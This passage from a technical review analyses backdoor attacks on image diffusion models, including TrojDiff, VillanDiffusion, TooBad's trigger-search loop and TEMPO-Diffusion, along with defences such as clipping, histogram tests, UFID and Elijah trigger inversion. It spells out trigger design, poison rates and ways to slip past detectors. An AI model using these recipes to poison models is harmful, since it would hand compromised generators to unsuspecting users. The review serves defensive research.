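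The measured effect on image quality depends heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the worst backdoored model's FID is 51% higher than the pretrained DDPM's but within 5% of the clean fine-tuned model's. Omitting the fine-tuned baseline made the attack in BadDiffusion look beneficial to image quality, and would have made the attack in TrojDiff look harmful to it.

Fine-tuning had opposite effects because the two groups started from models of very different quality. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model from scratch with the same public code for 800,000 steps, and its FID settled at 5.23, much worse than the pretrained model's 3.18. When they fine-tuned the pretrained model for equally long, its FID rose towards 5.23, and a backdoored model followed nearly the same curve. Further training seems to move a model towards the quality its training setup can reach, worsening an unusually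 good starting model and improving a poor one.

The largest increase over the matched baseline is 0.73, for the digit target with the blended trigger under DDIM on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues give a maximum of 0.57 because they average the two triggers. Even the 0.73 may be partly due to chance. On CelebA with DDIM, one backdoored model scores 0.89 better than the clean baseline and another scores 0.58 worse. A backdoor is unlikely to improve ordinary faces that much, so differences of this size probably have other causes, such as the randomness of training. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would settle this.

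TrojDiff suggests that class targets reduce image quality more than a single-image target because they take up more of the network's capacity. The CIFAR-10 results with DDPM fit this explanation, with average FIDs of 4.72 for horses and 4.80 for the digit, compared with 4.61 for the single Mickey Mouse image. On CelebA, however, the single image has the highest average FID under both samplers. The attacks also used different amounts of target data, so the CIFAR-10 pattern is weak evidence about capacity.

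The only sign of a less visible loss of quality is in recall. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, five of the six backdoored models have lower recall than the clean fine-tuned model, by up to 2.1 percentage points, so their images may be slightly less varied. One of the five values may be a copying error, because two models with different targets have the same precision and recall. With DDIM, recall falls at most 0.14 points below the baseline.

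TrojDiff may also preserve clean image quality better than BadDiffusion because it adds triggered samples to the clean ones instead of replacing them. The network still trains on every clean photograph, however many triggered samples the attacker uses.

### VillanDiffusion and the larger loss on CelebA-HQ

Chou and colleagues also measured the clean quality of their VillanDiffusion models on CIFAR-10 with several ODE samplers. With the hat as the target, the FID was lower than the clean model's for every sampler at poison rates under 70%, and about 10% higher at a rate of 90%. BadDiffusion showed a similar pattern, and extra training is again a likely reason for the apparent improvement.

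The results on CelebA-HQ were worse. At a 20% poison rate, the FID was about 25% to 85% higher than the clean model's. The model in the BadDiffusion experiments started at 8.43, so its score would rise to between 10.5 and 15.6. A user who compared the backdoored model with the original could notice the loss in quality. Chou and colleagues write that they "believe training for longer epochs can further decrease the FID score".

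Too little training is an unlikely cause. The researchers trained VillanDiffusion on this dataset for 1,500 epochs, compared with 100 for BadDiffusion in their earlier experiment, and used batches a quarter of the size. VillanDiffusion therefore received 60 times as many weight updates, yet its FID got worse while BadDiffusion's improved.

The smaller batches could have lowered image quality, since they made each update noisier while the learning rate stayed the same. The mixed-precision arithmetic or the larger correction term for ODE samplers could also have contributed. The long fine-tuning may have degraded a good starting model, as it did in TrojDiff. Training a clean model in the same way for 1,500 epochs would show how much of the quality loss comes from the backdoor.

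The VillanDiffusion paper also covers triggers in text prompts, using Stable Diffusion, and the effect on FID again depends on the dataset. The backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one on a large set of captioned portraits, but not on a set of 833 Pokémon pictures.

### Why the scores do not carry over between papers

TrojDiff's backdoored CIFAR-10 models have FIDs below 5, and BadDiffusion's are around 8 or higher. TrojDiff's clean model was also far better, so its lower FIDs do not mean that its backdoor does less damage.

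TrojDiff also computes its scores from 50,000 generated images per model, while BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion use 10,000. FID tends to be higher with fewer images because chance differences in the feature statistics add to the measured distance, so even two samples from the same distribution have an FID above zero.

The choice of sampler can also change the score. The same clean Google model scores 14.83 with ancestral sampling, 16.3 with DDIM and 13.0 with DPM-Solver. These gaps are larger than most differences between backdoored models and a fair baseline, so a comparison has to use the same sampler for both models.

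### What FID cannot reveal

A good FID is almost no help in judging whether a model contains a backdoor, because the user's images all start from ordinary noise, which almost never contains the trigger. If a user generates 50,000 images, the chance of drawing even one noise tensor that gets halfway to the illustrative trigger from earlier is only about 1 in 20,000.

Even if the target appeared once, FID would hardly change, because one image among 50,000 contributes 1/50,000 of the average features and has a similarly small effect on the covariance. Somebody looking through the images might still notice a shoe among the animals and vehicles.

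Precision, recall and the Inception score, another quality metric that Chou and colleagues expect users to try, also measure only the model's output for ordinary noise.

The user compares the measured FID with the attacker's own description of the model, so the attacker can publish the true score. If fine-tuning has lowered the FID from 14.83 to about 8, the attacker can truthfully advertise the backdoored model as an improvement on the original.

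A poor FID isn't evidence of a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the FID of Chen and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model from 3.18 to 4.60, a much larger increase than any of their backdoors caused under the same sampler.

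## Later attacks: optimised triggers and lower poison rates

The three founding attacks use hand-picked triggers, such as a stop sign or a picture of Hello Kitty, and usually need a poison rate of about 10% to 20%. Since 2024, researchers have also used algorithms to search for triggers, which has produced fainter ones. One attack, TooBad, reportedly works at a poison rate of 1% or less. Another, TEMPO-Diffusion, does not need anyone to put a trigger in the starting noise.

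### Why a network can learn a trigger in noise

A noise predictor benefits from knowing what images look like and from any regularity in the noise. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of the noise by training a network on random tensors instead of images. With ordinary noise, their network reached an average loss of 0.187, and the lowest any network could reach on this task is 0.184.

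When the noise came from number generators with hidden patterns, the loss could fall below 0.184, the limit for networks that don't use the patterns. When the same networks were given ordinary noise, their loss was above this limit. Networks trained on ordinary noise gained nothing from patterned noise, so the advantage came from training on patterned noise.

Deng and colleagues interpret TrojDiff's trigger in the same way, as a cue that the network learns because it always comes with the target. Suppose the target is a single image y. A network that recognises the trigger then knows both y and μ, and the noise follows by subtraction:

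ε = (x_t − a_t y − s_t μ) / (s_t γ)

The loss on triggered samples can therefore approach zero, whereas an ordinary photograph always leaves some uncertainty.

The study does not prove that this is how TrojDiff works. Its patterns were present in all the training noise and carried no information about the image underneath, while a trigger is a fixed shift in a minority of samples. The experiments used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and did not measure how faint a trigger can be before a network fails to detect it.

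### Triggers that people cannot see

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, optimised the trigger together with the model, alternating between the two. They first hold the model fixed, run DDIM from ε + δ, and adjust the trigger δ to move the output closer to the target, with a cap on the size of each entry of δ. They use DDIM because it takes fewer sampling steps, and the calculation has to store every intermediate tensor, which is impractical over a thousand steps. They then hold the trigger fixed and train the model on clean and poisoned samples.

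Their training label contains the exact DDIM correction derived earlier for BadDiffusion's path. They also replace the poisoned photograph r with the trigger alone, so the second forward process ends in the same distribution that triggered generation starts from.

Another version draws a new trigger from N(δ, I) for every image. Adding it to ordinary noise doubles the variance, so the network could detect the trigger from the variance alone, as with TrojDiff's blended noise.

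Hiding the trigger matters most when it is in a photograph, since people rarely look at noise tensors. Li and colleagues also attacked text-guided inpainting, using a small network to add a faint pattern to the visible part of the user's picture. The pattern is meant to make the backdoored model return the target whatever the text prompt. A user could pass on such a picture without noticing the pattern, whereas BadDiffusion's eyeglasses are easy to see.

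In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead used an image classifier to create their trigger. They trained a generator network to produce a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. They used this pattern as the trigger in VillanDiffusion's training procedure.

Han and colleagues report that UIBDiffusion succeeds more often than earlier attacks at low poison rates, but Truong and Le found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with the hat as the target. In their tests, UIBDiffusion succeeded on 16% of triggered samples at 5% poisoning and 74% at 10%, compared with 38% and 96% for VillanDiffusion with a stop sign as the trigger. Truong and Le were promoting a rival attack, so their comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a pattern designed to confuse a classifier has no connection with the hat, and there is no obvious reason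 for a network to learn it more easily than a stop sign.

### How TooBad finds its trigger

Truong and Le noticed that some triggers work better than others under identical training. A clean model given triggered noise produces a wrong image, and with some triggers that image is closer to the target. TooBad, which they released in June 2026, searches for such a trigger before backdoor training begins.

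The search keeps the clean model frozen and changes only the trigger δ, over 50 iterations. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a step t and a batch of 32 noise tensors ε.
2. Run the clean model's reverse process from ε + δ down to step t. Call the result M(ε + δ, t).
3. Mix the target y with the same noise, using the ordinary forward formula, and adjust δ to bring the two results closer together.
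4. Limit every entry of δ to between −0.15 and 0.15, and set all but the largest 20% of entries to zero.

The quantity that step 3 reduces is

L(δ) = E ‖a_t y + s_t ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

At t = 0, this compares the finished image with the target. At higher t, it compares a partly denoised tensor with a partly noised target, so the trigger has to steer the whole reverse process towards the target's forward process.

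The attacker then trains the backdoor using VillanDiffusion's forward process and label. TooBad blends the trigger into the whole training photograph, whereas VillanDiffusion pastes a patch over part of it. Truong and Le argue that the weights need to change less because triggered noise already leads the clean model part of the way to the target. An attacker who cannot access the victim's model during the search can use another diffusion model instead.

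Truong and Le describe TooBad as the first attack to optimise triggers directly within the diffusion process. Li and colleagues had already done this in 2024, although they compared only the finished image with the target. Truong and Le's earlier paper, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), also used trigger recovery to strengthen existing backdoors.

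### TooBad at low poison rates

In the main experiment, Truong and Le fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models for 50 epochs with the hat as the target. They generated the images with a stochastic solver in 1,000 steps and averaged the results over three runs.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion, success | UIBDiffusion, success | TooBad, success | TooBad, MSE | TooBad, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 0.033 | 0.69 |
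| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% | 0.0038 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% | 0.0023 | 0.96 |

A poison rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images out of 50,000. At a 10% rate, VillanDiffusion has a higher SSIM (0.986) than TooBad, although Truong and Le write that TooBad beats both rivals on every measure at that rate. TooBad's main advantage is at rates of 5% and below. The VillanDiffusion results look credible, since 38% at a 5% rate is close to the 34% estimated earlier for BadDiffusion with the grey box and the hat.

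TooBad also trains faster. At 5% poisoning, it reached nearly 100% success within three to five epochs, while both rival attacks still failed. Five epochs at that rate expose the network to 12,500 poisoned samples, compared with 125,000 over BadDiffusion's 50 epochs.

The trigger search takes about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 epochs of training. Truong and Le call this added time negligible. An attacker who stops after five epochs would spend nearly a third of the total time on the search, but the whole attack would still take only about 17 minutes.

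The results were similar for other targets. At 0.2% poisoning, the attack succeeded 66% of the time for a cat and 63% for a stop sign, and at 5% poisoning it succeeded 99% of the time for both. On a latent diffusion model for CelebA-HQ, TooBad succeeded 98% of the time at 5% poisoning, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion and 19% for UIBDiffusion.

NCSNs again needed far more poison. TooBad reached a 69% success rate at a 25% poison rate, about what rival attacks achieved at 50%. The reported errors don't fit this success rate. An average MSE of 0.392 with 69% of attacks succeeding would require the failures to average more than 1, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The error may be on a different scale or contain a misprint.

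TooBad differs from VillanDiffusion in both its trigger and how it adds the trigger to the photograph, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the optimisation caused the improvement. UIBDiffusion is a partial control, because it also spreads a faint pattern over the whole photograph and did worse than the stop sign. A random pattern with the same limits as TooBad's trigger would be a better control.

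The main comparison covers only stochastic sampling. VillanDiffusion's label has to match the sampler, so TooBad's success at a 1% poison rate with stochastic sampling does not show that it needs as little poison with DDIM or DPM-Solver.

A TooBad attacker, like a BadDiffusion attacker, controls the training code and can choose any poison rate. The practical benefits of a low rate are therefore shorter training and possibly less damage to clean images. Truong and Le report a lower FID for TooBad than for both competing attacks at poison rates between 0.2% and 5%.

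### A trigger that may be too faint for its success rate

The limits on TooBad's trigger are hard to reconcile with its success rates on CIFAR-10. A starting tensor has 3,072 entries, so the trigger can shift at most 614 of them, each by at most 0.15. The best test for such a trigger uses a weighted sum of the entries. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this sum averages 0 for ordinary noise and at most 0.15 × √614, or about 3.7, for triggered noise. The same kind of calculation gave 12 for the illustrative 14 × 14 trigger and 3.5 for the 4 × 4 one.

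At a distance of 3.7, the two kinds of noise overlap noticeably, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma limits how well any procedure can tell them apart. A model that turns 98% of triggered tensors into the hat must also turn at least 4.8% of ordinary tensors into the hat. The minimum rises to 8% for a success rate of 99%. This calculation is not from the TooBad paper. It applies to any network and sampler because only the starting tensor carries the trigger.

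A CIFAR-10 model that produced the same hat once in every 20 images would be easy to notice. A difference in scale could resolve the conflict. If the limit of 0.15 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, the shift is twice as large on the model's scale of −1 to 1. The distance then becomes 7.4 and the overlap almost disappears, but the trigger is then also twice as strong as the stated limit suggests.

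### TEMPO-Diffusion: a backdoor that ordinary noise can activate

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, June 2026) objects that attackers cannot access the starting noise on a victim's machine. In its scenario, the victim downloads a model that generates images of a requested class and uses it to make training data for a classifier. When the victim requests one particular class, some of the images contain a small mark. The classifier learns to associate the mark with a class, and the attacker can later mislead it by putting the mark on an input.

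The mark in the experiments is an 8 × 8 magenta square, so its appearances are easy to count. Aiken and colleagues point out that a real attacker could choose something subtler. They used inpainting, in which the model fills in a box in an existing picture. Besides CIFAR-10, they tested on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, and CALISA, their own collection of Canadian and US signs.

The attack confines the trigger to a window of timesteps during training. If the window runs from step 750 to step 250, poisoned samples of the victim class have three phases:

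- Above step 750, there is no trigger and the target is the ordinary image.
- From step 750 to step 250, the noise contains a small trigger and the target is the marked image.
- Below step 250, the trigger is gone but the target is still the marked image.

Training samples from other classes also contain the trigger but keep their ordinary targets, so the backdoor applies only to the victim class.

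Generation runs from step 1,000 downwards, so the model starts normally and can turn towards a marked image once it enters the window. This happens in only some of the images generated from ordinary noise, and the small trigger probably makes it possible. On GTSRB, a 4 × 4 trigger led to marks on about 15% of images from ordinary noise, compared with about 1% for an 8 × 8 trigger. TEMPO-Diffusion relies on confusion between small triggers and ordinary noise, which is a drawback for BadDiffusion.

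Windows in the first or middle part of generation worked well, but a window covering the last 500 steps mostly failed. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the late steps have too little influence on the image.

The table gives results for the middle window and a 4 × 4 trigger. In the one-to-one attack, a request for the victim class can return a marked image of another class. In the same-class attack, the marked image belongs to the requested class, and in the all-to-one attack it can belong to any class. The last column gives the share of marked test images that fooled a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the generated data. Each cell lists the result for ancestral sampling first and DDIM second.

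| Dataset | Attack | Marked images, ordinary noise | Marked images, triggered noise | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5% / 18.0% | 29.7% / 92.2% | 90.6% / 69.7% |
| | Same-class | 8.8% / 10.2% | 14.3% / 97.7% | 96.5% / 49.2% |
| | All-to-one | 15.0% / 11.7% | 20.3% / 98.4% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% / 21.9% | 23.6% / 29.7% | 80.3% / 98.5% |
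| | Same-class | 11.5% / 10.9% | 14.1% / 72.7% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| | All-to-one | 6.2% / 7.8% | 36.5% / 81.2% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% / 3.9% | 2.7% / 50.8% | 100% / 53.8% |
| | Same-class | 11.7% / 13.3% | 17.4% / 71.9% | 64.4% / 28.6% |
| | All-to-one | 18.4% / 14.8% | 23.0% / 75.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

Adding the trigger to the starting noise makes a large difference with DDIM but usually little with ancestral sampling, probably because of the window. Above step 750, the network treats the trigger as ordinary noise, and ancestral sampling gradually replaces it with fresh noise. On the usual schedule, ancestral sampling would leave only about 11% of the trigger by step 750, whereas deterministic DDIM would keep nearly all of it.

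The classifiers can learn the mark from very few images. The one-to-one attack on CALISA with ancestral sampling succeeded every time, even though only about 27 of the 1,000 images generated for the victim class (2.7%) were marked. A bright magenta square is unusually easy to learn, so a subtler mark might need more examples.

Same-class attacks were the least effective on the traffic signs. The one-to-one attack was supposed to affect a single class, but the classifiers also misread marked images of other classes. Aiken and colleagues concede that the one-to-one attack is not yet suitable for its purpose.

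The attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unmarked test images by at most 4.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives the loss on CIFAR-10 as about 12%, which doesn't match its table. Aiken and colleagues also call the effect on FID negligible in all cases, which is fair for the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 with DDIM, however, the FID rose by 1.8 to 3.2 points, compared with at most 0.73 for TrojDiff against its matched baseline.

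### BadRSSD

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026 Findings) attacks a diffusion model that also learns compact representations of images for use in other tasks. The trigger is a small patch in the input image, not in the starting noise. Training moves a triggered image's representation to that of the target, and the model then reconstructs the target from it.

At 5% poisoning, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 92% with DDPM sampling, 88% with DPM-Solver, 79% with an Euler sampler and 72% with DDIM. Their standard for success must be looser than the one used for the attacks above, since the MSE is between 0.13 and 0.25. On CIFAR-10, they describe the backdoor as partial at 5% poisoning and complete at 10% to 20%.

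### The attacks compared

| Attack | How the backdoor is activated | Poison rate | Trigger | Samplers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Triggered noise or image | About 10% on CIFAR-10 | Visible box or object | Ancestral; largely fails with DDIM and DPM-Solver |
| TrojDiff | Triggered noise and a special sampler | About 9% to 33% | Blended picture or white patch | Its own versions of DDPM and DDIM |
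| VillanDiffusion | Triggered noise or image | 10% to 20% on CIFAR-10 | Visible box or object | Many ODE samplers |
| UIBDiffusion | Triggered noise | 74% success at 10% in a rival's test | Faint pattern | Ten samplers |
| TooBad | Triggered noise | 93% success at 1% | Faint pattern on 20% of entries | Stochastic solver, 1,000 steps |
| TEMPO-Diffusion | A request for the victim class, with ordinary noise | Set as a share of the victim class | Small patch in the training noise | DDPM and DDIM |
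| BadRSSD | Triggered image | 5%, with a looser standard of success | Small patch in the image | DDPM, DDIM, DPM-Solver and Euler |

The results for TooBad, TEMPO-Diffusion and BadRSSD, including TooBad's success at 0.2% poisoning and TEMPO-Diffusion's effect on classifiers, come from the researchers who designed them. Han and colleagues, Truong and Le, and Wang and colleagues also report that their attacks largely escape detection, but each group tried only two or three detectors. Truong and Le, a rival group, also tested UIBDiffusion and confirmed that it escapes detection, but they found no advantage at low poison rates.

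## Defences that check the noise or alter the sampling steps

A user can defend against a trigger in the starting noise without changing the model's weights, either by altering the sampling steps so that the trigger loses its effect or by testing the noise and rejecting it if it looks unusual. In published tests, altering the steps weakened BadDiffusion but did little against VillanDiffusion's version for ODE samplers. Noise tests caught every triggered input in the main experiments, but they help only when the noise comes from an outsider.

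### Clipping the predicted image

Chou and colleagues write that they found a simple defence against BadDiffusion by accident. At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image and limits every pixel to the range from −1 to 1:

x̃_0 = clip((x_t − s_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / a_t, −1, 1)

It then uses the clipped estimate to compute the next tensor:

x_{t−1} = (√α_t · s_{t−1}² / s_t²) x_t + (a_{t−1} β_t / s_t²) x̃_0 + σ_t z

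Without the clipping, this is the ordinary ancestral step written differently. The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint, since the corresponding derivation in the VillanDiffusion paper has a plus.

With the grey box as the trigger, the corner pattern as the target and 20% poisoning, clipping raised the MSE from 0.00015 to 0.050 but barely changed the FID, which rose from 12.86 to 12.99. The table shows the results with clipping at several poison rates. Without clipping, the SSIM was at least 0.996 in every case.

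| Poison rate | Corner, MSE | Corner, SSIM | Hat, MSE | Hat, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.050 | 0.33 | 0.109 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 0.34 | 0.112 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.46 | 0.101 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.027 | 0.59 | 0.096 | 0.36 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that clipping mitigates the backdoor, but these results suggest that part of the attack survives. For the corner pattern, a clean model with clipping has an MSE of 0.079 and an SSIM of 0.07. By the hit-or-miss estimate used earlier for low poison rates, about 30% to 35% of triggered samples would still reproduce the target at 20% poisoning, and about 55% to 65% at 70%. For the hat, about a quarter of triggered samples would do so at 20% poisoning and about a third at 70%. The hat estimate assumes that the clean model's printed MSE of 14.3 is a misprint for 0.143, because 14.3 is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

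### Why clipping weakens BadDiffusion

Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns the sampler to the clean process. They looked at intermediate images from one backdoored model but left the detailed mechanism to future work.

BadDiffusion's own formulas support their guess. The calculation here is not from the paper. On the second forward process, the network outputs ε + c_t r, with c_t close to s_t / 2, so the estimated clean image is approximately

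x̂_0 ≈ y + ((1 − a_t)² / (2a_t)) · r

At the start of generation, a_t is about 0.006 and the multiple of r is about 80, so the estimate is far outside the pixel range wherever the trigger is. Each early step shrinks the current tensor by about 1%, but the estimate is large enough, despite its tiny weight in the formula, to restore the 1% that the trigger loses. Clipping cuts the estimate down to 1, so the trigger fades while fresh noise keeps the overall noise level up. After the first 100 of 1,000 steps, about 40% of the trigger would be left with clipping, compared with 98% without it.

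Ordinary images already have pixel values between −1 and 1, so clipping should make little difference to the estimates for clean generation. In the experiments, clipping slightly improved the original model's FID, from 14.83 to 14.31.

The mechanism may also explain why clipping works less well at high poison rates. A network trained on more poisoned samples may respond to a fainter trigger and start denoising towards the target before the trigger has faded.

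### Clipping with ODE samplers

Chou and colleagues later tested clipping on their CIFAR-10 VillanDiffusion models, with the stop sign and the grey box as triggers. With most ODE samplers, clipping left the backdoor working (its MSE stayed low) and damaged clean images (their FID rose sharply).

The BadDiffusion formula clips the predicted clean image, whereas the VillanDiffusion paper describes clipping every latent, meaning the noisy tensor x_t itself. Clipping the latents is much more destructive because it reduces the variance of pure noise from 1 to about 0.52. The network would then receive tensors with far less noise than it was trained on, which could account for the poor clean images.

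Only the ancestral sampler kept a stable FID in this comparison, but its results came from the earlier paper. If the researchers clipped the predicted image in one experiment and the latents in the other, the difference in FID may have little to do with the type of sampler.

Even so, clipping the predicted image would probably not stop the ODE version. Its correction is about s_t instead of s_t / 2, and the estimated clean image becomes

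x̂_0 ≈ y − (1 − a_t) · r

This stays between roughly −2 and 2 at nearly every step. Outside the trigger area, where the triggered noise has no shift, it equals the target. Clipping therefore changes it little, and the backdoor does not depend on an estimate 80 times too large. No published result cited here tests this directly, but it is consistent with the VillanDiffusion experiment, in which most backdoors survived.

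Chou and colleagues had warned in the BadDiffusion paper that clipping might not withstand more advanced attacks.

### Averages expose a shift that single pixels hide

A service that receives starting noise from a caller can test whether it looks like a draw from N(0, I), but checking a single pixel value is almost no help. If the trigger adds 0.5 to each pixel and the defender flags any value above 3, the check flags about 0.6% of triggered pixels and 0.13% of ordinary ones.

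The average over a patch is far more informative. The standard grey box covers 14 × 14 pixels, or 196 values in each colour channel. The average of 196 independent standard normal values has a standard error of 1/√196, or 1/14. A mean shift of 0.5 is therefore

0.5 / (1/14) = 7 standard errors

in one channel. Ordinary noise would deviate that far in the same direction about once in a trillion draws. Combining the three channels raises the distance to about 12, as in the earlier illustration.

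The defender does not need to know where the patch is. A 14 × 14 square has only 361 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, and checking them all would raise the chance of a false alarm only to about one in a billion per channel. Averaging the whole image is simpler but weakens the signal, since most pixels have no shift. In this example, the whole-image average over all three channels is off by 5.3 standard errors.

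An average can miss a pattern whose light and dark areas cancel out, so a defender would also want to check the variance. TrojDiff's blended noise has low variance, which makes it especially easy to detect this way.

### A histogram test for triggered noise

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *DisDet*, developed a test that compares the whole distribution of values. The defender sorts the values of the incoming tensor into 50 bins, does the same with ordinary Gaussian noise, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms:

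D = Σ_b p_b · ln(p_b / q_b)

Here p_b is the share of the incoming values in bin b, and q_b is the share for ordinary noise. Two tensors of ordinary noise differ slightly by chance, so the defender first measures D on many clean draws and sets the threshold at the mean of those D values plus three standard deviations.

Sui and colleagues tested DDPM and DDIM models on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels. The triggers were TrojDiff's Hello Kitty picture and, for BadDiffusion, a pair of eyeglasses.

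| Starting noise | Average D, CIFAR-10 | Average D, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Detection threshold | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| TrojDiff, Hello Kitty | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| BadDiffusion, eyeglasses | 0.269 | 0.260 |

The test caught all the triggered inputs and let through at least 99.8% of ordinary ones. A false alarm is a minor inconvenience for an honest user, who can draw new noise and try again. Checking one CIFAR-10 input took 0.0014 seconds, without running the diffusion model. Detection is easier on larger images because chance differences average out. A CelebA tensor has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 tensor, and ordinary noise of that size has about a quarter of the divergence found in CIFAR-10 noise.

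The result for BadDiffusion may not apply to the original attack, because Sui and colleagues' threat model blends the trigger with the noise, as TrojDiff does. They appear to have blended the eyeglasses trigger too. A plain black background blended at γ = 0.6 would produce values with a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The divergence of these values from ordinary noise is 0.27, almost exactly the reported score.

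A histogram also doesn't record where the values are, so the test is weaker against patches. For the 14 × 14 patch with a shift of 0.5, the expected score on CIFAR-10 would rise only from 0.031 to about 0.036, well below the threshold. The average over the patch separates the same noise from ordinary noise by many standard errors, so a defender would benefit from running both tests.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Sui and colleagues detected TrojDiff's patch 90.4% of the time. The patch is nearly solid white, which adds a cluster of similar values to the histogram. The detection rate must depend heavily on the patch's size, because a 3 × 3 patch, for example, accounts for only 27 of the 3,072 values.

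The same study finds that triggers can be made harder to detect, and it recommends that future defences use a different approach.

### Filtering the noise instead of rejecting it

A defender could also try to remove the trigger from the noise and then generate an image from what remains. Sui and colleagues tried two standard image filters on the noise given to a TrojDiff model with a single target image. Gaussian smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, and a median filter reduced it to 6%.

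Filtering severely degraded clean images, raising their FID from 4.59 to 30.86 with smoothing and 37.15 with the median filter, compared with 4.63 for the histogram test. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so adjacent values become correlated and their variance falls. The network was trained on independent values and produces poor images from anything else. Sui and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated filter could remove the trigger while keeping the noise Gaussian.

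### Comparing the images from slightly different noise

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, examine the images instead of the noise. Their detector is for a defender who can query a model but cannot inspect its weights. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the incoming noise and add a little fresh Gaussian noise to each, with a weight such as 0.01.
2. Run the model on the original and all the copies.
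3. Convert the images into feature vectors with a pretrained network and measure how similar they are to one another.
4. Reject the input if the overall similarity is too high.

The idea is that triggered noise keeps producing the target, while ordinary noise produces varied images. Comparing features instead of pixels should also help when the target is a class, since images of two different horses can have similar features. Because one cannot add Gaussian noise to a prompt, Guan and colleagues test text-to-image models by appending unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt and checking whether the image changes.

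UFID's reported average AUC is nearly 100% for models without text prompts and 90% for models with them. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector with a perfect AUC could still perform badly if the defender chose the wrong threshold. On models without prompts, UFID's AUC was within 1% of that of TERD, a detector that needs access to the weights, but its precision was up to 8% lower and its recall up to 7% lower.

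UFID does not depend on what the trigger looks like, so it could catch faint triggers that a histogram test misses. Guan and colleagues, who developed UFID, criticise DisDet for missing such triggers. UFID requires several generations per request instead of one, although they call the overhead acceptable.

The method's main assumption, that a small change to ordinary noise significantly alters the image, is doubtful for ODE samplers. Images from ancestral sampling would differ even without that change, but with deterministic DDIM, a 1% change should usually alter the image only slightly. Ordinary inputs could then also produce very similar images and trigger false alarms. Guan and colleagues' theoretical argument does not resolve this, because they assume that clean images are more varied than backdoored ones.

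### Who can use these defences

A service that draws its own noise already blocks this route and doesn't need to test the noise. The tests are useful when a service accepts a starting tensor from the caller. Sui and colleagues imagine a company that allows this so that customers can save the noise behind an image they like. The company could avoid the risk by letting customers save a seed number instead. Sui and colleagues also describe compromised hardware that adds a trigger to all the noise it generates. A test could catch this trigger only if it ran after the hardware had added it.

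Neither kind of detector works well for image repair, where the trigger can be an object in a photograph. The starting tensor contains a real picture, so it would differ from N(0, I) even without a trigger. UFID treats similar outputs as a sign of a backdoor, but several repairs of the same photograph should look alike anyway. Clipping can still be used because it requires no knowledge of the input, but it has the weaknesses described above.

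TEMPO-Diffusion also gets past any test of the starting noise, because ordinary noise can activate its backdoor. No defence in a user's software affects an attacker who runs their own copy of the model, as in TrojDiff.

Someone auditing downloaded weights can add clipping to the sampler but has no triggered input to examine unless they first recover the trigger from the model.

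## Defences that recover the trigger and repair the model

A defender who has only a model's weights can search for the trigger by optimisation, a method called trigger inversion. If the search finds a pattern that makes the model behave suspiciously, the defender can reject the model or try to remove the backdoor. The three main inversion methods, Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse, had detection rates close to 100% in their developers' tests. However, Elijah did much worse when other groups re-tested it, and the published tests of all three cover only attacks from 2022 and 2023.

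### Pruning neurons

In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues tried adversarial neuron pruning, which does not look for the trigger. This defence, developed for image classifiers, disturbs the weights of individual neurons to find the ones most closely tied to the backdoor, then removes them. It was unstable on diffusion models, where a small change in the learning rate could ruin the result.

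In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) set trigger-sensitive weights to zero, but the backdoor tended to return after fine-tuning, and in one model the target image even began to appear from ordinary noise. Removing whole channels from the network worked better, but choosing the channels required a recovered trigger.

### Elijah: a shift that survives a denoising step

The first trigger inversion method for diffusion models came from An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, a team that included all three authors of BadDiffusion. It exploits the correction term, which makes a backdoored network add a multiple of the trigger to its noise estimate. Elijah looks for a pattern τ that reappears in the network's output in a fixed proportion λ, by minimising

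L(τ) = ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Averaging over many noise tensors ε removes the ordinary noise from the output, so what remains comes from τ. The search uses only step T, the first step of generation, where the defender knows the distribution of the input. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 because it gave the best detection results when they tried values from 0 to 1 on some of their models.

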